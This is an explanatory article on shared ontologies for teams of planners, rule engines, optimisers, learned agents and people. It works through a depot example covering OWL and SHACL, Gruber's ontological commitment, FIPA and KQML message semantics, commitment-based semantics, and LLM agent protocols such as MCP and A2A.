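# Shared Ontologies for Teams of People, Planners, Optimisers and Learned Agents

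## What a shared ontology is and what agents agree to by using one

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a domain, the relations that can hold among them, and the rules those relations obey. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Artificial intelligence researchers borrowed it in the 1980s, and since the early 1990s it has mostly meant a document that people write so that separate programs can exchange information about the same things. Museums, for example, exchange records through the CIDOC Conceptual Reference Model, an ontology for cultural heritage that has been maintained for more than two decades. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026) cite it as evidence of both the value of careful ontology design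 and the effort it requires.

The need for a shared ontology is easiest to see when very different agents work on one problem. An agent here is any person or program that takes in information about a situation and acts on it. In a depot where crates must be loaded into vans, a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, represents the situation as a list of true statements and a list of actions that change them. A rule engine represents it as conditions and consequences, such as "if the crate is hazardous, block the loading". An optimiser uses only numbers, perhaps a variable that equals 1 when a certain crate goes into a certain van and 0 otherwise, with inequalities for the weight limits. A trained model that classifies crates from photographs turns each image into a score. The dispatcher tells a colleague that the cleaning stuff had better go in the other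 van.

All five are dealing with the same crates, but a program can't work out from the five descriptions alone that the dispatcher's "cleaning stuff", the planner's `c2` and the optimiser's second column are one object. In *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026) propose an ontology as the common language of a whole enterprise, with a similar mix of planners, rule-based agents, optimisers, learning agents and people in mind.

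### Classes, relations, rules and facts

Let the depot have two vans and three crates. Van A carries up to 500 kg and van B up to 300 kg. Crate C1 holds food and weighs 200 kg, C2 holds hazardous goods and weighs 250 kg, and C3 holds ordinary goods and weighs 300 kg. Hazardous goods may not travel with food. In plain notation:

```
CLASSES
  Van
  Crate, with subclasses FoodCrate, HazardousCrate, OrdinaryCrate

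RELATIONS
  capacity(van, kg)    the greatest total weight the van may carry
  weight(crate, kg)    the weight of the crate with its contents
  in(crate, van)       the crate is inside the van

RULES
  1. No crate belongs to more than one of the three subclasses.
  2. If in(x, v) and in(y, v) and FoodCrate(x),
     then not HazardousCrate(y).

FACTS
  Van(A)              capacity(A, 500)
  Van(B)              capacity(B, 300)
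  FoodCrate(C1)       weight(C1, 200)
  HazardousCrate(C2)  weight(C2, 250)
  OrdinaryCrate(C3)   weight(C3, 300)
```

A class is a kind of thing. A relation links things to one another or to values such as numbers. A rule, or axiom, holds in every situation for every member of the classes it mentions. A fact concerns particular things. Tzitzikas and colleagues write an ontology as ⟨*C*, *R*, *A*⟩, for classes, relations and axioms, and treat the facts as a separate set that must be consistent with the ontology. By this definition, the first three blocks above are the depot's ontology, and the last block is a small set of facts written in its vocabulary.

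Suppose a loader records the first loading fact, `in(C1, A)`. It follows that C2 is not in van A, although nobody typed that in. If C2 were in van A too, rule 2, with C1 as *x* and C2 as *y*, would imply that C2 is not hazardous, but the store lists it as hazardous. The recorded facts therefore entail the new one. As W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines the term, one set of statements entails another if every possible arrangement of the world that makes the first true also makes the second true. This test is strict, so the facts entail less than a person might casually assume. They do not entail that C2 is in van B, for instance, because C2 may be on the depot floor.

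If a second loader now records `in(C2, A)`, the rules and facts together imply both that C2 is hazardous and that it is not. They cannot all be true, so the set is inconsistent; a set that implies no contradiction is consistent. Finding the contradiction does not show where the mistake is. C1 may have left the van an hour ago without anyone updating the record, or somebody may have put the wrong label on C2. It is also possible that every record is accurate and the van has been loaded dangerously, in which case the rule has correctly detected the problem.

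Data can be consistent with an ontology and still be false. If a clerk wrongly enters C2's weight as 150 kg, every rule above still holds, and a planner that relies on the figure may overload a van. Because consistency alone does not make a fact correct, Tzitzikas and colleagues would have a system accept an update to an AI agent's memory only if the result stays consistent with the ontology and the update also passes the applicable evidence and version checks. Not every system checks for contradictions. W3C lets implementers decide whether their software detects inconsistencies and how much of the entailed information it gives users.

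### What a missing fact means

Two agents can share every term in a depot's ontology and still act differently because they interpret missing information differently. For example, an unlabelled crate may arrive when the depot's data store has no record of whether it is hazardous. Under a closed-world reading, any unrecorded fact counts as false, so an agent would conclude that the crate is not hazardous and may travel with food. Under an open-world reading, an unrecorded fact counts as unknown, so a careful agent would ask before loading the crate.

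The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the web's standards for this kind of work. RDF is a format for storing facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (C1, in, A). OWL is a language for writing the ontology itself. Its logic takes the open-world reading and lets software derive entailed facts. SHACL is a language for stating conditions that stored triples must meet, and a SHACL checker returns a list of violations.

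SHACL checks whether data meet a condition, whereas an OWL reasoner takes the same condition as true and infers new facts from it. *A Review of SHACL* (Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2021) gives the example of a condition that every employee must have at least one office number. When the data include an employee, Anne, with no office number, a SHACL checker reports a violation. If the condition is instead an OWL axiom, a reasoner finds no error and infers that Anne has an office number that isn't recorded. Similarly, in the worked example in W3C's SHACL specification, Calvin works for an organisation that the data don't list as a company. This violates the SHACL condition that employers be companies, but a reasoner given the equivalent OWL axiom would infer that the organisation is a company.

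Neither reading is right for everything in the depot. If every loading passes a scanner, it is reasonable to treat `in` as closed, so that anything without a scan is taken not to be in the van. This is not reasonable for hazard labels, because people forget to apply them and a wrong guess can have serious consequences. A team that shares an ontology has to decide this for each relation, because the list of terms does not specify it.

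### The agreement about content

Tom Gruber wrote *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993) at Stanford University, when several groups were trying to make knowledge-based programs reusable. He argued that programs that exchange knowledge need conventions at three levels: the format of the language in which they write statements, the protocol by which they pass messages (requests, replies and so on), and the content, meaning the things the statements are about. Proposals for common formats and protocols already existed, but they were deliberately independent of subject matter, so a separate document, the ontology, is needed to supply the conventions for content.

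His example was a planning program offered as a service over a network. It takes descriptions of objects, events, resources and constraints, and returns a plan that assigns times and resources. A customer with the right format and protocol still could not use it without knowing what its developers meant by a resource or an event. So the parties agree on a vocabulary in which objects "provide", "require" and "produce" resources, time comes in "points" and "durations", and events "allocate" and "deallocate" resources. He took these terms from an ontology drawn up by a United States military research programme on planning and scheduling.

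In the same paper he defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", a phrase that most later definitions repeat or amend. A conceptualization is the set of objects, concepts and relationships that somebody presumes to exist in an area of interest, a simplified view of the world adopted for some purpose. The depot's conceptualization includes vans and crates but leaves out drivers, fuel and weather. The specification is the written document. A later, equally familiar version is "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025) explains that "formal" means the constraints on using the terms are written in a formal language such as first-order logic, and "shared" means the knowledge is common to a group and accepted by it, rather than one person's view.

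Guarino and Giaretta (1995), early critics of the definition, objected in *Ontologies and Knowledge Bases* to the notion of conceptualization that Gruber had taken from a textbook by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson. The textbook describes five blocks in two piles on a table and identifies each relation with the things it currently holds of, so the relation of resting on the table is the set {c, e}. If the blocks are restacked, the set changes, and so by this account does the conceptualization, even though "on the table" still means the same thing. Guarino and Giaretta proposed that a relation in a conceptualization is a function that gives, for each possible state of affairs, the set of things that stand in the relation there. The meaning then stays fixed while the sets vary. Any ontology that agents use over time needs this change. Van A's contents differ between eight o'clock and noon,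 and if `in` were only its current list of pairs, every loading would give the depot a new ontology.

Neuhaus (2018), in *What is an Ontology?*, objected more bluntly that a definition should use clearer terms than the one it defines. "Conceptualization" is less clear than "ontology", which makes the famous phrase an "intellectual placebo". Others found the phrase too broad because it covers everything from a glossary to a full logical theory. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology*, accepted this breadth. He treats an ontology as a tool defined by its use, so a plain list of terms for querying a search service would qualify. Neuhaus seems right that the phrase does little to explain what an ontology is to somebody who does not already know. For a team of agents, though, Gruber's account of what an agent agrees to by using an ontology is more useful, and it does not depend on the word "conceptualization".

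### What commitment requires

Under the definition in Gruber's *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (1993), an agent commits to an ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the ontology's definitions. A program's observable actions are what passes through its interface, which Gruber reduces to two operations, *tell* (giving the agent a statement) and *ask* (putting a question to it). The agent's internal workings don't matter, so the depot's optimiser can keep its columns of ones and zeros, provided that it accepts and returns statements about crates and vans that respect the ontology's rules.

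Suppose an agent accepts `in(C1, A)` and is then asked whether C2 is in van A. If it answers yes, it has broken its commitment, because its statements together contradict rule 2. If it answers no, it has drawn the entailed conclusion. If it answers that it does not know, it has still kept its commitment. Gruber states that commitment to a common ontology guarantees consistency, but not completeness, with respect to the questions and statements that the vocabulary can express. An agent need not answer every question that can be posed in the shared terms, or know what the other agents know. The dispatcher may know that C3's customer has cancelled while the planner knows the delivery times, and both can use the word "crate" in the same way without sharing everything they know.

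This guarantee rules out certain wrong answers but doesn't ensure a right one, so an agent that replied "unknown" to every question would meet its commitment without helping the team. Gruber acknowledged that how to specify which inferences an agent can make was an open research problem. He also described the usefulness of common ontologies for sharing knowledge as a hypothesis that was still being studied at the time.

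Definitions in a shared ontology resemble the type declarations in a program library. A compiler can check that one module passes another the right type of data without looking at how either module works, and a checker can test statements against an ontology in the same way. An ontology also resembles a database schema, which describes the tables a database has and what may go in them. Gruber compares the statements of a committed agent to the rows of a table, which have to satisfy the table's integrity constraints. However, a typical schema describes records of particular things, while an ontology's terms can appear in general statements such as "some van has room for every food crate". A planner needs statements of that kind to express constraints on resources.

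Programs commit to an ontology only figuratively. Gruber noted in a footnote that the programmers are the ones who commit to using the terms consistently. Eleven years later, in an interview with the AIS SIGSEMIS Bulletin (2004), he called every ontology "a treaty", a social agreement among people who have a common motive for sharing. His example was the World Wide Web, where hyperlinks depend on the agreement that an address identifies the same object no matter who follows it or when. Early web servers often broke this agreement by putting details of a visitor's session into the address. Those addresses conformed to the standard, but search engines could not index the pages and users could not bookmark them or mention them in an email. Mechanical checks would have missed the problem because the formal rules did not include the part of the agreement that the servers broke.

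### Designing for agents that do not exist yet

Gruber offered five criteria for judging the design of ontologies meant for sharing knowledge among programs.

*Clarity* requires that definitions convey their intended meaning and do not depend on the setting in which they were written. Definitions should be stated in logic where possible, and a complete definition, which gives necessary and sufficient conditions, is better than a partial one. The depot falls short because `HazardousCrate` is only a name, so two agents may disagree about whether a crate of car batteries is hazardous without either breaking a rule. A complete definition might say that a crate is hazardous if and only if its contents appear on a named official list.

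An ontology is *coherent* if whatever follows from its axioms agrees with its definitions, including the informal ones. If the axioms contradict an example in its manual, the ontology is incoherent even when the axioms are consistent with each other.

*Extendibility* asks that later users be able to add special terms without revising the old ones, as the depot could add `RefrigeratedVan` under `Van`.

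Under the principle of *minimal encoding bias*, designers avoid basing definitions on what is convenient for a particular notation or program. Gruber illustrated this with his own attempt to define a physical quantity, such as a length of 3 metres. His first version paired a number of type "double-float" with a unit from a fixed list of seven, including the metre, the second and the kilogram. He objected to the number type because how many bits a computer uses to store a number is not a property of a length, and to the fixed list because it excludes people who use other units. His second version allows any real number as a magnitude and makes units a class that anyone can add to. By the same standard, the depot's `weight(crate, kg)` is a shortcut. It works as long as everyone at the depot uses kilograms, but it will be the first thing to change when a partner firm sends weights in pounds.

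*Minimal ontological commitment* is the principle that an ontology should make as few claims about the world as its purpose allows. A designer follows it by choosing the weakest theory that still supports the communication and defining only the terms that the communication needs.

Minimal ontological commitment seems to conflict with extendibility, because the designer must claim as little as possible while anticipating future tasks. Gruber called the contradiction only "apparent". He argued that an extensible ontology can consist of a very general theory plus the means of defining specialised terms later, so nobody has to accept the specialised vocabulary in advance. His units example supports this, since the second version makes fewer claims about the world than the first and accommodates more users.

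The depot is a harder case because its relation `in` has places for a crate and a van but none for time. Suppose the depot starts planning a whole day ahead, with food in van A in the morning and hazardous goods in the afternoon. A designer can leave `in` unchanged and add a new relation with a place for the trip. This technically satisfies extendibility, but the team then has two ways of stating where a crate is, and somebody has to teach every older agent when to use each. Including trips from the beginning would have avoided this, but every early agent would have had to handle a distinction it didn't need. The tension looks real here, and no general theory removes the choice, because the designer has to guess which distinctions will matter.

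Another drawback of a weak theory is that agents can disagree about anything its axioms leave open. The fewer axioms it has, the more they can disagree while all remaining committed to it.

### A language and a schema

A shared ontology can be used in two ways, which require different amounts of agreement. Used as a language, it fixes what terms mean. `in(C2, A)` has the same meaning in a question, an order, a forecast or a denial, and an agent can understand it without believing it. Used as the schema of a world model, the ontology structures a record of what is true now and what can change.

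Guarino and Giaretta separate rules from facts using a theory of four sentences: apples are fruit, pears are fruit, a certain object is an apple, and that object is red. Only the first two belong to what they call the ontological theory. They are true in every state of affairs, so several agents can share them whatever each has observed. That one apple is red is a fact about a particular moment. In the depot, rule 2 always holds, while `in(C1, A)` is a fact about a particular moment.

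A world model needs facts about the current situation and an account of how they change. A set of triples doesn't include that account. W3C describes RDF graphs as static snapshots, so adding or removing a triple yields a different graph. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina define a world as having six parts: entities, relations among them, possible states, actions that agents may take, a transition function that gives the state resulting from each action, and constraints on states and transitions. The depot has entities, relations, a constraint (rule 2) and a vocabulary for describing states, but no actions. Someone still has to specify that `load(c, v)` is possible when crate *c* is on the depot floor, and that afterwards `in(c, v)` is true. The world model consists of the ontology, the stored facts about the current situation (the shared state) and the permitted actions.

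A team may want to share a language without sharing records. Two haulage firms can exchange messages in the depot's terms while each keeps its own records, and Gruber's ontological commitment covers this case. One firm may then record C1 as in van A while the other records it as on the floor. Both firms are keeping their commitments, because each firm's statements are consistent with the rules. If the firms decide to run the depot from a single shared state, they can keep at most one of the two records and will need a way to decide which.

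## How agents exchange messages in a shared vocabulary

Firms that keep separate records have to coordinate through messages, and the ontology covers only part of each message. Suppose a scanner at the door of van A reads the label on crate C1, and the program behind it reports this to the planner. In the format that FIPA (2002), a standards body whose initials stand for Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, laid down for such messages, the report looks like this (with the agents' names shortened):

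```
(inform
  :sender       scanner
  :receiver     planner
  :content      "((in C1 A))"
  :language     fipa-sl
  :ontology     depot
  :reply-with   scan-118)
```

The first word, which FIPA calls the performative, gives the type of act. The `content` field holds the statement, and `language` names the grammar for parsing it, here that of a logical language of FIPA's own. The `ontology` field names the document that defines `in`. The planner will include `scan-118` in any answer so that the scanner's program can match the answer to the right report.

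Changing the first word to `query-if` would turn the same content into a question. In a `request`, one agent asks another for an action instead of a fact, so the content would be something like `(load C1 A)`. The depot's ontology still lacks actions, so its agents can report facts and ask questions in the shared terms but can't request an action until somebody adds one such as `load`.

### From sender to receiver

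The scanner's program has to convert its own data, perhaps a barcode and a door number, into `C1`, `A` and `in`. Message software then packages the result for a network protocol such as HTTP. The planner's software reads the outer fields before the content. If it has no ontology called "depot", it can reply with the act `not-understood` and give the unknown ontology as the reason. This reply also indicates to the scanner's program that its report had no effect. FIPA (2002) defined 22 acts in a separate library, and `not-understood` is the only one that every compliant agent must implement.

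If the planner has the ontology, it can look up `in`, store the fact and apply rule 2 to infer that the hazardous crate C2 is not in van A. The ontology defines `in` but does not specify which physical crate is called C1, and two firms may each have a C1. The planner must also decide whether it trusts the scanner enough to believe the report, because under FIPA it can conclude only that the sender believes the content and wants the receiver to believe it too.

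FIPA made only the performative mandatory. A sender may leave out the ontology when everyone in the community knows which one applies. But FIPA gave no method for working out an omitted value, and it warned that programs that omit fields may not work together.

### KQML and FIPA-ACL

The format is older than FIPA. Around 1990 a group of mostly American researchers began the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which had modest government funding and aimed to let knowledge-based programs exchange knowledge. According to Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, the programme built a separate language for each level at which Gruber thought programs needed conventions: KIF for writing statements, Ontolingua for defining vocabularies, and the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) for passing messages. KQML software ignored the content of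 a message except to find where it ended. An intermediary program could thus route a question about a share price to the right server using only the outer fields, one of which named an ontology of stock-exchange terms.

KQML originally had no formal account of what its message types meant, and its designers let any community add new types. Labrou and Finin later supplied one, with conditions that must hold for the sender and the receiver before and after each message. These conditions allow an agent to `tell` another something only if it knows that the other wants to know. The scanner's unprompted report would break this rule. For such cases, Labrou and Finin suggested an additional type, `proactive-tell`.

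FIPA's Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL) kept KQML's syntax and based it on a more thorough logic. In practice the logic had less influence than the syntax. Labrou and Finin observed that "using" either language had come to mean parsing messages, queuing them and sending them over a network. Small differences in how systems did this largely explained why systems using the same language often could not communicate.

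### The meaning of "inform"

FIPA defined each act by what the sender must believe and what it hopes to bring about. For `inform`, with *i* as the sender, *j* as the receiver and φ as the statement, the definition is:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
   FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
   RE:  B_j φ
```

B_i φ means that *i* believes φ. Bif_j φ means that *j* believes either φ or its negation. Uif_j φ means that *j* is uncertain but leans towards φ or its negation. FP stands for feasibility preconditions, which must hold of the sender for the act to be proper. RE stands for rational effect, the result for which an agent would choose the act.

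In the depot example, the scanner may inform the planner that C1 is in van A if it believes this and does not believe that the planner already has a view on the matter. The scanner can meet the second condition without finding out what the planner knows, as long as it doesn't tell the planner something it thinks the planner already knows. If it thought the planner was unsure, it should use `confirm` instead. If it thought the planner believed C1 was on the depot floor, it should `disconfirm` that. The sender cannot count on the rational effect, which is that the planner comes to believe the report.

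FIPA has no act of promising. The nearest is `agree`, by which an agent informs another that it intends to carry out an action once some condition holds. A loader that agrees to load C1 has therefore only reported an intention, which FIPA defines as a goal that the agent keeps until it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible. If C1 is still on the floor at noon, the dispatcher can't tell whether the loader never intended to load it or came to believe that the job was impossible.

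### Singh's objection

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, argued in 1998 that definitions of this kind make compliance impossible to test. To conform to FIPA, an agent that sends a message has to satisfy the preconditions, and for `inform` both are about the sender's beliefs. Suppose the planner acts on the scanner's report and van A turns out to be empty. The scanner broke the standard if it did not believe the report but only made a mistake if it did, and an outside observer cannot tell which happened. Inspecting the code may not help, because most programs contain nothing labelled "beliefs", and a list with that label may not determine what the program does. FIPA acknowledged in the standard itself that it had not solved the problem of demonstrating that a given program is correct with respect to the formal model.

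Singh also thought the preconditions were too narrow for ordinary dealings. People make a deal final by repeating the agreed price. But a seller who does this believes that the buyer already knows the price, so under FIPA's definition the seller cannot properly inform the buyer of it.

Specialists largely came to accept his view. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), nine researchers, including Singh, agreed on two points, though they disagreed about much else. The first was that in open systems, where agents have different owners and nobody can inspect all the code, the meaning of a message has to rest on social notions rather than mental ones. The second was that FIPA's semantics is unsuitable for such systems.

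### A promise as a public commitment

Singh and others proposed a social notion, the commitment. It is a debt from one agent to another and has four parts: a debtor, a creditor, a condition (the antecedent) and what the debtor owes if the condition comes true (the consequent). This kind of commitment differs from an ontological commitment, which concerns only the use of the vocabulary.

Let the loader promise the dispatcher that if C1 is on the depot floor by 09:00, it will be in van A by 10:00:

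```
C(loader, dispatcher,
  on_floor(C1) by 09:00,
  in(C1, A) by 10:00)
```

| Time | Event | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | The loader sends the promise | Created, but conditional |
| 08:50 | C1 arrives on the depot floor | The loader now owes the loading |
| 09:40 | The door scanner records C1 in van A | Discharged |
| 10:00 | No scan has recorded C1 in van A | Broken (if the 09:40 scan never happened) |

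Anyone with the messages and the scans can work out the right-hand column without knowing what the loader believed or intended. If C1 had not arrived by nine, the loader would have had no obligation.

The check depends on the ontology in ways the definition of a commitment does not show. The loader and the dispatcher must mean the same thing by `in`, or they may disagree about whether a crate on the van's tail lift is in the van. They also need a vocabulary for time, which the depot's ontology lacks. Fornara and Colombetti, two of the nine researchers, favour OWL for message content but note that it has no temporal operators. The last row of the table also depends on the closed-world reading of `in`. Under an open-world reading, the dispatcher could never establish from the record alone that the loader had broken its promise.

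Delays can also leave agents disagreeing about whether a commitment holds. If the dispatcher withdraws the job at 08:30, after the loader has sent its promise but before it arrives, the loader may consider itself bound while the dispatcher thinks nothing is owed. Chopra, who researches this problem, points out that messages between real systems cross in transit and that no single record of the conversation exists. He proposes defining the operations on commitments so that the two sides cannot end up with incompatible views. This requires additional software that the agents must share.

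Reports fit the scheme less well than promises. On Singh's account, an agent that informs another of something commits itself to its being true. If a scanner reports that C1 is in van A and the van is empty, the scanner has failed in that commitment, whatever it believed. Jones and Artikis doubt this. They accept that C1 ought to be in the van after such a report, but in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven. A scanner's function is to report reliably, and in their view that differs from a personal obligation. The difference affects how the depot should respond when a report turns out to be wrong. If the report created an obligation, somebody owes the planner something, but if it was only an indicator, the right response is to trust the scanner less.

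### What the mentalist side can answer

FIPA's defenders answer the complaint that programs have no beliefs by pointing out that the standard never required a program to store them. FIPA stated that a goal or an intention could be implicit in the programming assumptions of a simple Java program. Belief is then a way to describe what the program does. This keeps the definition from being absurd, but it makes compliance even harder to test, because a designer can describe almost any program as believing what it sends.

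A better answer is that mental definitions help an agent decide what to say. A commitment only provides a test of whether the loader has kept its word. With FIPA's rational effect, an agent that wants the planner to know where C1 is can search for an act that has that effect. Bentahar, another of the nine, accepts public definitions of meaning but thinks that beliefs and intentions are still important in choosing what to say. Singh answers that this reasoning belongs inside each agent and should stay out of the shared language, and that KQML and FIPA went wrong by mixing the two.

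The testing problem is also smaller when one owner controls all the code. JADE, a widely known Java framework for building agents, offers FIPA's message types without their semantics, but the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes an extension with a belief base and a planner that checks messages as agents send and receive them. The extension rejects, for example, an `inform` whose content is an action, although that check needs only types, not beliefs. A firm that writes every agent in its own depot can give them all the same belief store and require their messages to be consistent with it. It cannot do this with a partner's agents, which are the ones whose sincerity is in doubt. FIPA's standard excludes cases in which an agent might not want to be sincere.

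Singh's scheme is the better choice for messages between firms. It does not make anybody keep a promise. Dignum, also one of the nine, complained that it only moves the difficulty, because the link between an agent's commitments and its behaviour is undefined. Chopra replied that behaviour is the agent's own affair and that commitments are valuable because they make a breach recognisable. The consequences of a breach, such as a penalty or a worse reputation, are up to the institution in which the agents deal with each other.

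### Protocols for LLM agents

LLM agents, which are large language models that act through tools or messages, mostly use newer protocols that draw little on this debate. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) write in *Fetch.ai* that earlier agent research used ontologies to address the problem of shared meaning, and they judge that work on LLM agents is largely uninformed by that research.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a language model to outside tools such as databases. When its maintainers released a new version on 28 July 2026, they counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes how a client asks a server for its list of tools and then calls one by name. Each tool has a schema that fixes the fields and data types of its inputs, and it may have another for its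 outputs. If it has an output schema, the server must return results that fit it, and the client should check them.

The meaning of a field goes into a free-text description. The specification's example is a weather tool whose output has a field `temperature` of type `number`, described as "Temperature in celsius". Software can check that the value is a number, but only a person or model reading the description can tell that it is in Celsius. Suppose the depot offers a tool that returns `weight` as a number, with the description "Crate weight", and an American partner's agent assumes the figures are in pounds. It gets 200 for C1 and 300 for C3, calculates a total of 500 pounds (227 kg), and assigns both crates to van B, which can carry 300 kg. The real load is 500 kg, but every message passes its schema check.

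Tool names are also local to a server. A name should be unique within its server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search` that does something different. Identifiers for individual things are local too. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version removed sessions from the protocol, and a server that has to remember something between calls now issues an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. An identifier for a shopping basket, for example, means something only to the server that issued it.

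Agent2Agent (A2A) is for agents that hand work to each other. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines tasks, messages and the results of tasks, along with operations to send a message and to look up, list or cancel a task. Agents work together using what they declare and exchange, and need not reveal their internal thoughts, plans or tools, so Singh's objection to private mental states doesn't apply to A2A. But none of its operations resembles a promise. If one agent promises to have C1 loaded by ten, the promise is in the text of a message, and the other agent has to recognise it there.

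An A2A agent describes itself to others in an Agent Card. In the trimmed version that Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents, the required fields include a name, a description of what the agent does, the interfaces through which others can reach it, and a version. A client uses the first listed interface it supports. If it supports none of them, the connection fails, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to A2A version 1.0. The connection does not fail if the two agents mean different things by "crate".

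The third effort is the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which covers conversations between people and agents as well as between agents. Ecma International, a standards body in Geneva, published five standards and a technical report for it in December 2025 (Ecma International, 2025). Ecma presents NLIP as a universal "envelope" that should replace hard-coded interfaces between programs. Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026) lists one standard that defines the protocol, three that cover its use over particular transport systems, and one that deals with security, but none that provides a vocabulary for a subject such as freight.

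These protocols can manage without an ontology field because a language model that reads "Weight in kilograms" will usually handle the number correctly, whereas a program of the 1990s could not use an English sentence. Wooldridge and colleagues regard this command of ordinary language as a real advance over the earlier agents. The problem arises when the description is vague or missing. FIPA gave the planner a standard reply, `not-understood`, for a message in an unknown ontology. A language model given only the word "weight" can always find some plausible reading, and the sender gets no sign that the model guessed.

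MCP and A2A both allow extensions, so the depot and its partners could add a field that names the ontology, as FIPA messages did. They could also require a receiver without that ontology to refuse the message, which FIPA did not. The American agent would then either have the definition of `weight(crate, kg)` or decline the job. The partners would have to maintain the extension themselves, and it would add little to a tool whose description already reads "Weight in kilograms". It would help more with `HazardousCrate`, because a one-sentence description can be interpreted in different ways and a wrong interpretation puts dangerous goods next to food.

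## How planners, rule engines and optimisers use one domain model

A planner can receive a message that crate C1 is in van A, but it still needs the depot's terms in a form it can compute with. Planners, rule engines and optimisers each accept problems only in their own formalism, so somebody has to translate the ontology once for each of them. The depot's problem, putting each of three crates into one of two vans, is small enough to translate by hand.

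### A planner's version

Many planners take their input in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that planning programs could compete on the same problems. A PDDL task has two parts. The domain lists the types of object, the predicates (statements that can be true or false of objects) and the actions. The problem lists the particular objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

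The classes `Van` and `Crate` become PDDL types, and the relation `in` becomes a predicate with the same two arguments. The subclasses could also become types, but predicates are easier to test than types in a PDDL condition, so `food` and `hazardous` are predicates here. The weights and the room left in each van become numbers.

```
(:types van crate)
(:predicates (in ?c - crate ?v - van)
             (on-floor ?c - crate)
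             (food ?c - crate)
             (hazardous ?c - crate))
(:functions  (weight ?c - crate)
             (room ?v - van))

(:action load
  :parameters (?c - crate ?v - van)
  :precondition (and
    (on-floor ?c)
    (>= (room ?v) (weight ?c))
    (not (and (food ?c)
              (exists (?d - crate) (and (in ?d ?v) (hazardous ?d)))))
    (not (and (hazardous ?c)
              (exists (?d - crate) (and (in ?d ?v) (food ?d))))))
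  :effect (and
    (in ?c ?v)
    (not (on-floor ?c))
    (decrease (room ?v) (weight ?c))))
```

An action's preconditions must hold before the planner may use it, and its effects are the changes it makes. The ontology needs one statement to keep food and hazardous goods apart, but the planner loads crates one at a time, so it needs one condition for adding food to hazardous goods and another for adding hazardous goods to food.

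The problem file supplies the facts:

```
(:objects A B - van   C1 C2 C3 - crate)
(:init (on-floor C1) (on-floor C2) (on-floor C3)
       (food C1) (hazardous C2)
       (= (weight C1) 200) (= (weight C2) 250) (= (weight C3) 300)
       (= (room A) 500) (= (room B) 300))
(:goal (and (not (on-floor C1)) (not (on-floor C2)) (not (on-floor C3))))
```

The planner now searches for a sequence of loadings that reaches the goal. Suppose it starts by putting C1 in van B. That leaves 100 kg of room, so the other two crates would both have to go into van A, but together they weigh 550 kg, which is too much for it. The planner goes back and puts C1 in van A instead. The hazard condition then keeps C2 out of van A, so C2 goes into van B, and C3 takes the last 300 kg in van A.

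The translator had to add a good deal, including the `load` action and the predicate for being on the floor. The ontology's formal rules also set no limit on the weight in a van. The limit appears only in the English note beside `capacity`, "the greatest total weight the van may carry". A program that translated just the classes, relations and rules would therefore produce a planner that overloads vans. Planners differ in how much of PDDL they accept. The widely used Fast Downward, for example, does not handle changing quantities such as `room`. A translator using it would have to state the weight limit in some other way, such as listing the combinations of crates that are too heavy.

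### A rule engine's version

A rule engine keeps a list of facts and compares the conditions of its rules with the list. When the facts satisfy a condition, the engine adds the rule's conclusion. The hazard rule becomes:

```
IF   in(x, v) and food(x) and hazardous(y)
THEN blocked(y, v)

IF   in(x, v) and hazardous(x) and food(y)
THEN blocked(y, v)
```

When the scanner reports `in(C1, A)`, the engine matches the upper rule with C1 as *x*, A as *v* and C2 as *y*, and adds `blocked(C2, A)`. The loading software can then keep C2 out of van A. When C1 leaves the van, the engine must withdraw `blocked(C2, A)`. Some engines do this automatically, but in others the programmer has to write a rule for it.

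A reasoner can apply the ontology's rule in both directions. If C2's label were missing and both crates were in van A, it would conclude that C2 is not hazardous, because otherwise the rule would be broken. The engine never infers this, since it only works from a rule's condition to its conclusion. This is better for the depot, because the fact that somebody has loaded a crate next to food doesn't show that the crate is harmless.

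The engine checks each loading step without looking ahead. If a loader puts C1 in van B and then C2 in van A, neither step breaks a rule. C3 then cannot be loaded, although there was a way to load all three crates at the start.

### An optimiser's version

For the optimiser, every pair of a crate and a van gets a variable *x*(*c*, *v*), which equals 1 if the crate goes into the van and 0 if it doesn't. That makes six variables and three kinds of constraint:

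```
Each crate goes into exactly one van:
   x(C1,A) + x(C1,B) = 1
   x(C2,A) + x(C2,B) = 1
   x(C3,A) + x(C3,B) = 1

No van carries more than its capacity:
   200 x(C1,A) + 250 x(C2,A) + 300 x(C3,A) ≤ 500
   200 x(C1,B) + 250 x(C2,B) + 300 x(C3,B) ≤ 300

Food and hazardous goods travel apart:
   x(C1,A) + x(C2,A) ≤ 1
   x(C1,B) + x(C2,B) ≤ 1
```

Three crates and two vans give eight possible loadings, so it is easy to check them all.

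| Crates in van A | Weight in A (limit 500) | Weight in B (limit 300) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 750 | B too heavy |
| C1 | 200 | 550 | B too heavy |
| C2 | 250 | 500 | B too heavy |
| C3 | 300 | 450 | B too heavy |
| C1, C2 | 450 | 300 | Fits, but breaks the hazard rule |
| C1, C3 | 500 | 250 | Fits and keeps the hazard rule |
| C2, C3 | 550 | 200 | A too heavy |
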